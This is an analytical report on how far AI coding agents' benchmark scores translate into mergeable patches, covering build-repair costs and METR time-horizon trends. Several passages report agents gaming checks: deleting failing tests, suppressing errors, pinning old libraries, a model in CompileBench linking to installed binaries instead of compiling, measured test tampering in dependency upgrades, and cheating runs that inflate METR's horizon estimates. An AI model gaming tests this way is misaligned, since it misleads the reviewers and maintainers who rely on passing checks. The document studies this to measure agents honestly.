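Poor code quality was a common reason for rejection, but some patches broke other parts of the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this area.

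METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made them more lenient than usual in that respect.

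The human baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The models' adjusted acceptance rate could therefore be between 26% and 38%, still well below their average test score of 56%.

### Acceptance rates in real projects

Acceptance rates recorded in real projects are much higher than the rate among METR's maintainers. For example, the rate was 85% at the company in He and colleagues' study and more than 90% among the developers Hua studied.

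These rates are per pull request, whereas *p* is per run. Suppose a developer starts ten runs, discards four results, repairs two by hand and opens pull requests for the remaining six. If colleagues merge five of them, including the two repaired ones, the acceptance rate is 83%. But only three of the ten runs produced a change that was merged as the agent wrote it, so *p* is 0.3. A record of pull requests on GitHub doesn't show the discarded runs, and it may not show who made the repairs.

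Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they give one tool small documentation fixes and another new features, the first will have the higher acceptance rate even if it is weaker. A merge doesn't always involve a second person, since the developers in Hua's sample usually merged their own pull requests. In open-source projects that receive patches from strangers, acceptance rates may instead understate quality, since a maintainer can reject a sound patch because nobody wanted the feature. Acceptance rates are therefore most useful within one team that keeps the same rules and kind of work and counts the runs it abandons.

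### What the issue leaves out

Agents also fail because the issue leaves out information they need. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests for each other, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. An agent that receives only the first message has to guess which behaviour the maintainers settled on in the discussion that followed.

Some of the missing information is in the repository, and an agent can look for it before it starts the repair. Suri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, tested a system that does this in a separate step:

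1. It maps the repository's classes, functions and imports.
2. A model reads the issue alongside the map and picks up to 15 places worth examining.
3. The model reads the code at each place, rates its relevance and notes where a fix might go. The system discards places with low ratings.
4. The model rewrites the issue, adding steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and hints about where to look and what to change.

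An ordinary coding agent then works from the new text. On one short bug report from Django, the agent failed after 21 steps with the original text and succeeded in six with the rewritten one. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three models solved in the same harness:

| Model | Original issue | Rewritten issue | Agent told to do the analysis itself |
|---|---|---|---|
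| DeepSeek R1 | 114 | 125 | 109 |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 209 | 177 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 183 | 207 | 158 |

Rewriting the issues raised the number solved by 8 to 13%, or two to five percentage points, though the paper's headline figure is 20%. All three models did worse when the agent was asked to do the same analysis during its run, so doing it as a separate step seems to matter.

The rewritten text also suggests where and how to fix the bug, so part of the gain comes from doing some of the repair in advance. This is clearest when one model rewrites the issues for another. DeepSeek R1 solved 108 issues from the original text and 164 after Qwen3 Coder rewrote them. But Qwen3 Coder solved 183 from the original text, so a buyer would have done better to use Qwen3 Coder alone.

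An agent can't learn from the repository about a decision that the maintainers made elsewhere. In the SymPy task, the developers wanted two other issues fixed in the same change, which the agent couldn't have learned from the issue text. A person can prevent a failed run by writing that down, but this takes some of the human time that the agent was meant to save. Missing context also doesn't fully explain why patches fall short. METR chose its 18 tasks from projects that hold their discussions in public, judged the issues clear enough to solve, and still found no patch ready to merge.

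### Tests of complete jobs

Benchmarks that require an agent to meet every part of a request give a lower estimate of its abilities. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes one that researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities published in November 2026. They searched 37,463 requests from real coding sessions for signs that the user had struggled, such as repeating a request or undoing the agent's changes by hand. From these they made 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, which they checked by running the modified application in a browser and reviewing its code.

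GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 69.9% of the criteria on average but completing only 26.4% of the tasks in full. Its failures cluster in certain tasks. Tasks have between eight and nine criteria on average, so if failures were spread at random, a model that met 70% of the criteria would complete only about 5% of the tasks. Astra completed 41% of the smaller edits, which could include instructions in images or recordings, and 17.9% of the changes that required coordinated work across a repository. The researchers picked requests that had already given users trouble, so Astra would probably complete a larger share of ordinary tasks.

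OpenAI reports higher figures for its own staff's work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The estimates are OpenAI's own, and its researchers have easier access to frontier agents than almost anyone.

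Epoch AI has tried the same thing with its own jobs, most of which aren't software maintenance. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave agents three tasks in February and found none of the results usable. When asked to copy the web interface of an economic model, Claude Code produced a working page in which many of the model's predictions were wrong. Another task was to write an article, and the researcher gave about forty comments over two rounds before deciding that he would rather start again.

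By October, Epoch AI had a set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. In November, Hong (2026) tested the successors of those two models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, so leading on benchmarks was not enough to produce work that their testers would accept.

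### How much of a higher score carries over

As a rough estimate from METR's maintainer study, each extra point on the benchmark came with about two-thirds of a point of adjusted acceptance. A straight line fitted to the five models' pass rates rises by about 28 points a year. METR estimates that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, or about 18 points a year.

The standard error of METR's estimate is 5.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of a point to a full point. The finding that acceptance rises more slowly also depends on which models and projects are included. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year and is not statistically significant. In scikit-learn, acceptance seems to have risen faster than test scores. METR considers it well established that acceptance is lower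 than test scores, but only weakly supported that it is growing more slowly.

Later gains on the same benchmarks may carry over less well. Once a score nears the limit set by flawed tasks, a model can raise it mainly by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require, which doesn't help with a new issue. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and the last part of the rise on SWE-bench Pro are therefore poor evidence that maintainers would accept more of the models' work.

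But scores on stricter measures have risen too, which wouldn't have happened if the progress had come only from bad tests. On the Alibaba researchers' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14.3% of tasks in full and GPT-6 Astra completed 26.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.3% and Claude Opus 5 completed 18.3%. OpenAI's estimate for two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. So newer models probably produce acceptable work more often, though much less often than the older benchmarks suggest.

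A gain at this low level can matter a lot to a buyer. In the running example, review costs a quarter of the human price, so even a free run loses money if *p* is below 0.25. If reviewers accepted exactly the tasks that the models completed in full, GPT-5.6 Sol would not be worth trying on work this difficult at any price, and GPT-6 Astra would be worth trying only if a run cost less than about $1.70.

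## Whether agents can repair failing builds reliably and cheaply

An agent repairing a failing build can run the failing check after every change, whereas an agent working on an issue cannot see the tests that its patch must pass. This should make build repair cheaper to automate, because most bad attempts will fail the check before a person has to read them. How much a team saves depends on how often a patch passes the check without fixing the underlying problem.

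### How builds fail

Developers call the automatic building and testing of each proposed change continuous integration, or CI. A server starts a clean machine, installs the libraries the project uses, compiles the code, and runs style checks and tests. Builds mainly fail in these ways:

- The code doesn't compile, for example because it contains a syntax error.
- A new version of a library changes or removes something the project relies on.
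- A test fails because the code no longer behaves as the test expects. Either the code or the test may be wrong.
- A "flaky" test fails at random, perhaps because it depends on timing, so the same code can pass one run and fail the next.
- The machine itself is at fault, for instance because it lacks a system library or can't reach an outside service.

*CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) collected 567 failures from 103 Python projects and gave them 893 labels in total, because many had more than one cause. A CI run often stops at the first failing step, so the log may show only one of several faults. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a test of agents on build and deployment work, found that in longer repairs agents often fixed the first error and then lost track of the rest.

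### From the log to a patch

js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for web archives, uses a library called glob to find files. Dependabot, a bot that proposes dependency updates, opened a pull request to move glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The project's code didn't work with the new version. An agent would repair it roughly like this:

1. It installs the new version in a copy of the repository and runs the checks to reproduce the failure.
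2. It reads the log and looks for the earliest real error, since later ones may only be consequences.
3. It compares the library's old and new interfaces. The project calls glob.sync, but version 10 provides a function named globSync, which the code must import by that name.
4. It changes the import and the call, then searches for other uses of the old function.
5. It runs all the checks again, and returns to the log if another error appears.

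*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this fix, which a human contributor made in the real project. The contributor also had to change the tests, because the tests used glob.sync to count files. A team therefore can't prevent cheating just by forbidding agents to edit tests.

### What a passing build proves

Agents repair many more failures when they can see test results. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent at Meta on 123 real test failures. The agent solved 28.5% without feedback and 43.9% when it could see test results after each edit, although it then took about twelve steps instead of seven. With five independent runs per failure, it solved 61.0% at least once. In *BuildBench* (2025), which asks models to compile open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 37.2% of the time in a single reply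 and 67.6% in an agent loop that also retrieved build instructions.

But an agent can also make a build pass by deleting the failing test, suppressing the error or pinning the old version of a library. Pinning the old version may leave a security flaw that the update would have removed. In Grabowski's *CompileBench* (2025), GPT-5-mini struggled to compile a 2003 version of GNU Coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, and instead created links to the commands already installed on the machine. The benchmark's checks caught this, but a check that only ran the commands might have passed.

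Luo and colleagues found test tampering in 71 of 1,262 failed attempts at dependency upgrades (5.6%). In another 154, the agent made no effective upgrade. These counts are approximate because AI models assigned the labels, and the first two models often disagreed.

An agent can also get a repair wrong without cheating. ArcadeDB, a database, moved to a new version of its query engine that reports an error when a sum exceeds the largest allowed integer. Codex and Copilot CLI, both running GPT-5.5, added code to preserve the old behaviour. The old test expected that behaviour, so the mistake showed up only in the project's updated test, which the agents couldn't see.

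Code that compiles often doesn't fix the issue the agent was given. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), where agents work on issues in the LLVM compiler, 22.4% of attempts produced code that built, but only 6.2% resolved the issue. Each attempt cost $0.19 on average, which works out to about $3 per resolved issue.

Flaky tests produce false passes without any mistake by the agent. If a test fails at random in a fifth of runs, a patch that does nothing will appear to fix it 80% of the time. Running the test three more times on the unpatched code is a cheap way to detect this, since such a test would fail all three runs only 0.8% of the time. Meta's system checks for flaky tests before it calls the agent. Muna and colleagues excluded unstable builds, so their results don't show how agents handle such builds.

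### What repeated tries cost

Suppose one repair attempt costs $0.70, including the build. It fixes the fault 35% of the time and makes the build pass without fixing the fault 5% of the time, so the build passes 40% of the time. A team that retries until the build passes needs 2.5 attempts (1/0.40) on average and spends $1.75. The chance that the passing build contains a real fix is 87.5% (0.35/0.40).

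| Tries allowed | Build passes | True fix | False pass | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 8.0% | $1.12 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 80.7% | 11.5% | $1.61 |
| No limit | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5% | $1.75 |

Giving an agent more attempts produces more passing builds, but the share of those builds that are correctly repaired stays at 87.5%. So the chance of ending up with a false pass rises from 5% to 12.5%.

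The share of correct results falls if some failures are harder to fix than others. Suppose each try has a 65% chance of a true fix for half of the failures and a 5% chance for the other half, and a 5% chance of a false pass for either half. The averages for a first try are the same as before. But if the team keeps trying until every build passes, only 71% of the results are right, and the average cost rises to $4.00. The later tries go mostly to the hard failures, where a pass is as likely to be false as true.

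Adding a different kind of check can raise the share of accepted builds that are right. If it caught 80% of false passes and wrongly rejected 10% of true fixes, 97% of the accepted builds would be right, at $2.15 each plus the cost of the check.

The machine's verdict also changes the rule for when an agent is worth trying. In issue work, a person reviews every attempt. In build repair, a person needs to review only the attempts that pass. If *q* is the chance of a pass and *p* the chance of a true fix, one try is worthwhile when

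*c* + *qv* < *pH*.

With the earlier figures of $30 for review and $120 for a human repair, the left side is $12.70 and the right side is $42, so a single try saves about $29. The saving falls to about $11 if someone has to review the failures too. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises false passes. Skipping review saves $30 per passing build, but each of those builds has a 12.5% chance of being bad, so skipping review loses money overall if a bad build costs more than $240 on average.

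### Benchmark results

The first build-repair benchmarks were small or narrow. Long Code Arena, a set of coding tests from 2024, included a build-repair task with 77 failures and judged each patch by rerunning the project's checks on GitHub. BUMP, also from 2024, collected Java builds broken by dependency updates. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on BUMP. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, completely fixed 27% of the builds when the prompt included the faulty line, the error message and the differences between the library versions.

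By September 2025, the best models could handle much harder compilation jobs. CompileBench tested 19 models on 15 tasks with unmodified open-source code. On the first try, models built curl with standard settings in 96% of attempts, but only 2% succeeded when they had to build it for a different type of processor with all its libraries included. Claude Opus 4.1 was the only model to manage this, using 36 commands. According to Willison's note on *CompileBench* (2025), it also solved all 15 tasks when allowed three tries, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 solved 93%.

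Scores were much lower on the 567 CI failures that Muna and colleagues collected. GPT-5-mini did best, repairing 107 of them, or 18.9%. Its success depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Occurrences | Repaired by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 35.5% |
| Code-quality rules | 208 | 17.8% |
| Failing tests | 115 | 13.0% |
| Syntax | 68 | 10.3% |
| Dependencies | 148 | 6.8% |
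| Environment | 32 | 3.1% |
| Package installation | 48 | 0% |

Messages about formatting usually include the exact line and the broken rule, but a version conflict doesn't show which requirement to relax. *PhantomRun* (2026) found a similar pattern in compile errors from embedded software, where the older model CodeLlama repaired 65% of syntax errors but only 31% of errors involving hardware dependencies.

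The scores from Muna and colleagues probably understate what agents can do. Their system submitted a single patch without running the checks first, so it couldn't use the feedback that makes build repair attractive. They also tested no frontier models. A fault counted as repaired only if the whole run passed, so one unsolved dependency problem could hide a correct formatting fix.

Model use cost $295 for all the failures, or $0.52 per attempt and $2.76 per repair. A cheaper version that searched the logs by keyword cost $62 and made about 60 repairs, at roughly $1 each. The other 47 repairs therefore cost about $5 each, equal to only two and a half minutes of human work at Ord's rate. These figures exclude the cost of the machines that run the checks. Even at this low success rate, the agent is worth trying under the rule above on a $120 job with $30 of review, because few of the failed attempts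 reach a person. If every passing repair is sound, the expected cost of a try is about $6 and the expected saving is about $23.

Luo and colleagues tested newer models on DepBench, a set of 203 dependency upgrades that required changes to the code. They designed it to prevent an agent from passing with the old version of the library. Each task had to meet four conditions:

1. The original project passes its checks.
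2. With the new library and the updated tests, it fails.
3. Adding the developers' repair makes it pass.
4. The repair and the updated tests fail without the new library.

GPT-5.5 solved 100 tasks (49.3%) in the Copilot CLI harness but only 34.5% in Claude Code. Sixty-five tasks were not solved by any of the ten combinations of model and harness. The most common problem was that the agent updated only some of the affected code. Instructions to read the migration guide and search for every affected use raised the best score to 56.7%. That gain is uncertain, since the original score alone has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Luo and colleagues do not report costs.

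Some DepBench failures may be unfair. One project had to adopt a GitLab library that stores ID numbers in a larger integer type. The library's migration guide lets developers either use the new type or convert back to the old one. Two agents converted some of the numbers back and failed because the hidden tests required the new type throughout. This resembles the flaw OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

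Agents also have to make a series of changes without breaking other things. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models develop projects over as many as 20 rounds of coding and testing. Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

### Repairs at software companies

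Meta has published the most detailed results from actual use. A bot identifies the code change that broke a test and passes the failure to the agent. If the agent's patch passes the tests and other automatic checks, a second model judges whether engineers would find it acceptable before it goes to an engineer for review. Of the fixes the agent published over three months, engineers reviewed 80% and merged 25.5%.

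The share of failures repaired was probably much lower, because the agent published only patches that passed. The production version solved 42.3% of the benchmark failures in a single run. If it had done equally well in production, engineers would have merged fixes for at most 11% of the failures it attempted. The benchmark left out failures that humans fixed by changing only tests or build settings. The agent used Llama models that are now old. Some rejected patches still gave engineers a useful starting point.

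The second model's judgement added less than its score suggests. In a trial, engineers had also rejected 86.7% of the patches it rejected. But they had rejected 187 of the 244 patches in the trial, so rejecting patches at random would have scored about 77%.

Other companies have published less about repair itself. SAP tested a model that locates CI failures in its HANA database project and proposes fixes, and found that records of past failures helped the model most (Bui, Grintz and colleagues, *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management*, 2026). *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) covers diagnosis, and engineers still do the repair. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) counts the pull requests from an agent that helps maintain its code, but that count doesn't show how many failures the agent repaired.

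Data on faults that appear after a merge are especially scarce. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated dependency upgrade passed its checks, then failed after release and affected users. Such failures do happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

Costs can also become excessive when agents run many checks. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026) describes a small company whose total bill for coding agents reached $10,000 a week. The agents fixed style errors and outdated dependencies along with other coding work. The company's cloud agents pushed unfinished work to GitHub about ten times as often as sessions run by people, and each push triggered more CI runs and AI checks. Some agents also read the full output of successful tests when they only needed to know that the tests had passed. The company cut its spending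 sharply within days and kept most of its speed, partly by running simple checks before sending work to CI.

### Compared with issue work

Agents do not generally score higher on build repair than on resolving issues. Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 43.3% of the DepBench upgrades but scored about 69% on SWE-Bench Pro, roughly 11 points below the figure Jiang and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5. The two benchmarks exaggerate the difference between build repair and issues, because flawed tasks inflate scores on SWE-Bench Pro and DepBench leaves out the easy updates a bot can complete alone.

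Build repair works better when the error message points directly to the fault, although ordinary formatting tools already fix many of those errors without a model. The evidence suggests that agents are no more reliable at dependency upgrades than at resolving issues, but failed attempts take little human time. Nobody seems to have repeated METR's maintainer study with build repairs, so the share of passing repairs that maintainers would merge remains uncertain outside Meta.

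## How far the trend in task length can be extended

A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks stops being informative once models solve most of them. Because a time horizon is a length of time rather than a percentage, forecasters can extend the trend past today's models to estimate when agents might manage a week-long job. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's horizons the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A buyer needs to know whether the trend also holds for work on a real repository, at a useful success rate and an affordable price.

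### How METR measures a time horizon

The test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
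2. The model attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR repeats this for other models and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

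The curve in step 3 can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*)

where *t* is the task length, *T* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

These are some of the horizons in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks in January:

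| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |

METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In March it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the horizons in the last rows of the table are probably a little high. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

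### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

METR's original 2025 analysis found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 update gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months, including the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

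The choice of tasks affects these figures. On METR's previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new set lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which may have made the trend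 since 2023 look faster than it will be on longer tasks. However, the horizon still rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, a doubling time of about 113 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is close to the four-month estimates.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so exponential growth in one measure needn't mean exponential growth in capability. This matters less to a buyer than to someone forecasting machine intelligence, because hours of human work determine *H*, the cost of having a person do the job. Two hours of that work cost about twice as much as one, however hard an AI finds the second hour.

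Human timings are another source of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, notes that the human testers had an eight-hour limit and that METR counted only those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. The analysis could not rule out the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would change the slope.

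### One and two more years of the same growth

If the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every *D* months, it is 12 × 2^(*m*/*D*) hours after *m* months. The three main estimates of the doubling time give very different results:

| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours (5 working weeks) | about 3,500 hours (88 working weeks) |
| 4 months | 96 hours (2.4 working weeks) | 768 hours (19 working weeks) |
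| 7 months | 39 hours (1 working week) | 129 hours (3 working weeks) |

The gap between the fastest and slowest estimates is fivefold after one year and 27-fold after two. An error in the starting point matters less over time. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the 12-hour figure moves the dates by about five months.

Epoch AI's index of general capability provides a partial check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles for every five points on the index. Epoch AI measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, which by that rule corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 months.

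Published forecasts are both above and below the four-month line, which reaches 57 hours in November 2026. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could then complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd meant 50% success, his estimate is closer to the seven-month line. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which has since been revised, was above even the 89-day line. It predicted that by late 2026 agents would complete tasks that take months, and that by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year.

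*METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget, and Ord expects the same. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown so far, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps to develop better AI. A METR investigation from November 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. But Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain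 much of it. If they are right, the faster growth would require ever more money to sustain and would be harder to extrapolate.

### The difference between 50% and 80%

All the figures in the extrapolation are for 50% success. How much shorter the tasks must be for a higher success rate depends on how failures happen. Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time). Success then follows a half-life, like radioactive decay:

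*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*T*, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one.

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on the earlier set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio was 0.09, far below the half-life model's 0.32. In METR's formula, that ratio corresponds to a *β* of about 0.58. The two models then give very different horizons at high success rates:

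| Required success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Broken tasks may also have lowered the 80% figure.

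A flat curve also means that success depends a lot on things other than task length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the mixed tasks, and a buyer usually doesn't know in advance which those are.

A 50% success rate can be enough for routine changes with good tests and a reviewer, because people will catch most failures. It isn't enough for a migration that runs unattended overnight, or for a series of changes that build on each other. Ten dependent changes that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 11% of the time. If the 80% horizon starts at 27 minutes and doubles every four months, it will take about 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the half-life model, it would take six or seven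 months.

Newer models may be more consistent. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25, close to the half-life prediction. But 16 hours is only a lower bound, so the ratio could be lower.

### Where the measurements run out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data and depends on a handful of results. METR therefore considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Even the slowest extrapolation puts the figure for February 2027 above that limit.

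Cheating has an even larger effect at this end of the scale. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is probably the most relevant to coding, because a maintainer has no use for a patch that only tricks the tests.

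On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

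Task length is more likely to keep growing in coding than in most other work, because developers can train models on problems with automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify. But repository work also involves design decisions that tests can't check, and the trend on checkable tasks is weaker evidence of progress on those.

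### Test tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its testers don't know the code in advance, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A developer who has worked on a project for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an agent that did it instead would save less than two hours of work.

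OpenAI's internal figures show what this could mean in practice. The estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, as discussed earlier. OpenAI also reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the first group of tasks takes 2.8 hours and the second takes 5.7 (the geometric midpoints), a curve of METR's form gives these horizons:

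| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. At 80%, it would take about a year and a half to double. The 80% estimate is much less certain because it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups, but it is still a reason to doubt METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates will grow as fast as those at 50%.

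Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools, and also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. His estimate for similar data from Google is nine minutes. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. He concludes that the well-known charts greatly overstate both what agents can do in real work and how fast they are improving.

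Part of that gap comes from whose hours are counted. Naam notes that experts in a field may finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the companies' hours are for their own experts, this could explain a factor of ten, leaving a gap of only three or four times. He also compares real work with horizons inferred from an index, since METR hasn't measured the same models on the same tasks. His evidence is stronger on the length of tasks than on how fast it grows, because OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at 50% success.

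Many of these jobs are also unlike repository maintenance. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a success rate of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure, which is closer to ordinary coding. OpenAI also found that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

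Success also rose while researchers were spending more on agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show how much agents would have improved on a fixed budget. Neither do METR's horizons, because METR's method doesn't fully specify a budget for tokens or other resources.

### A horizon measured in money

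In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon," the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to make quick progress at first and then make little more, while people progress more steadily, so the agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human achieves more on larger ones.

METR tried this in the model-training test mentioned earlier. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two of them and an AI model's estimates that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, which it valued at $2,500.

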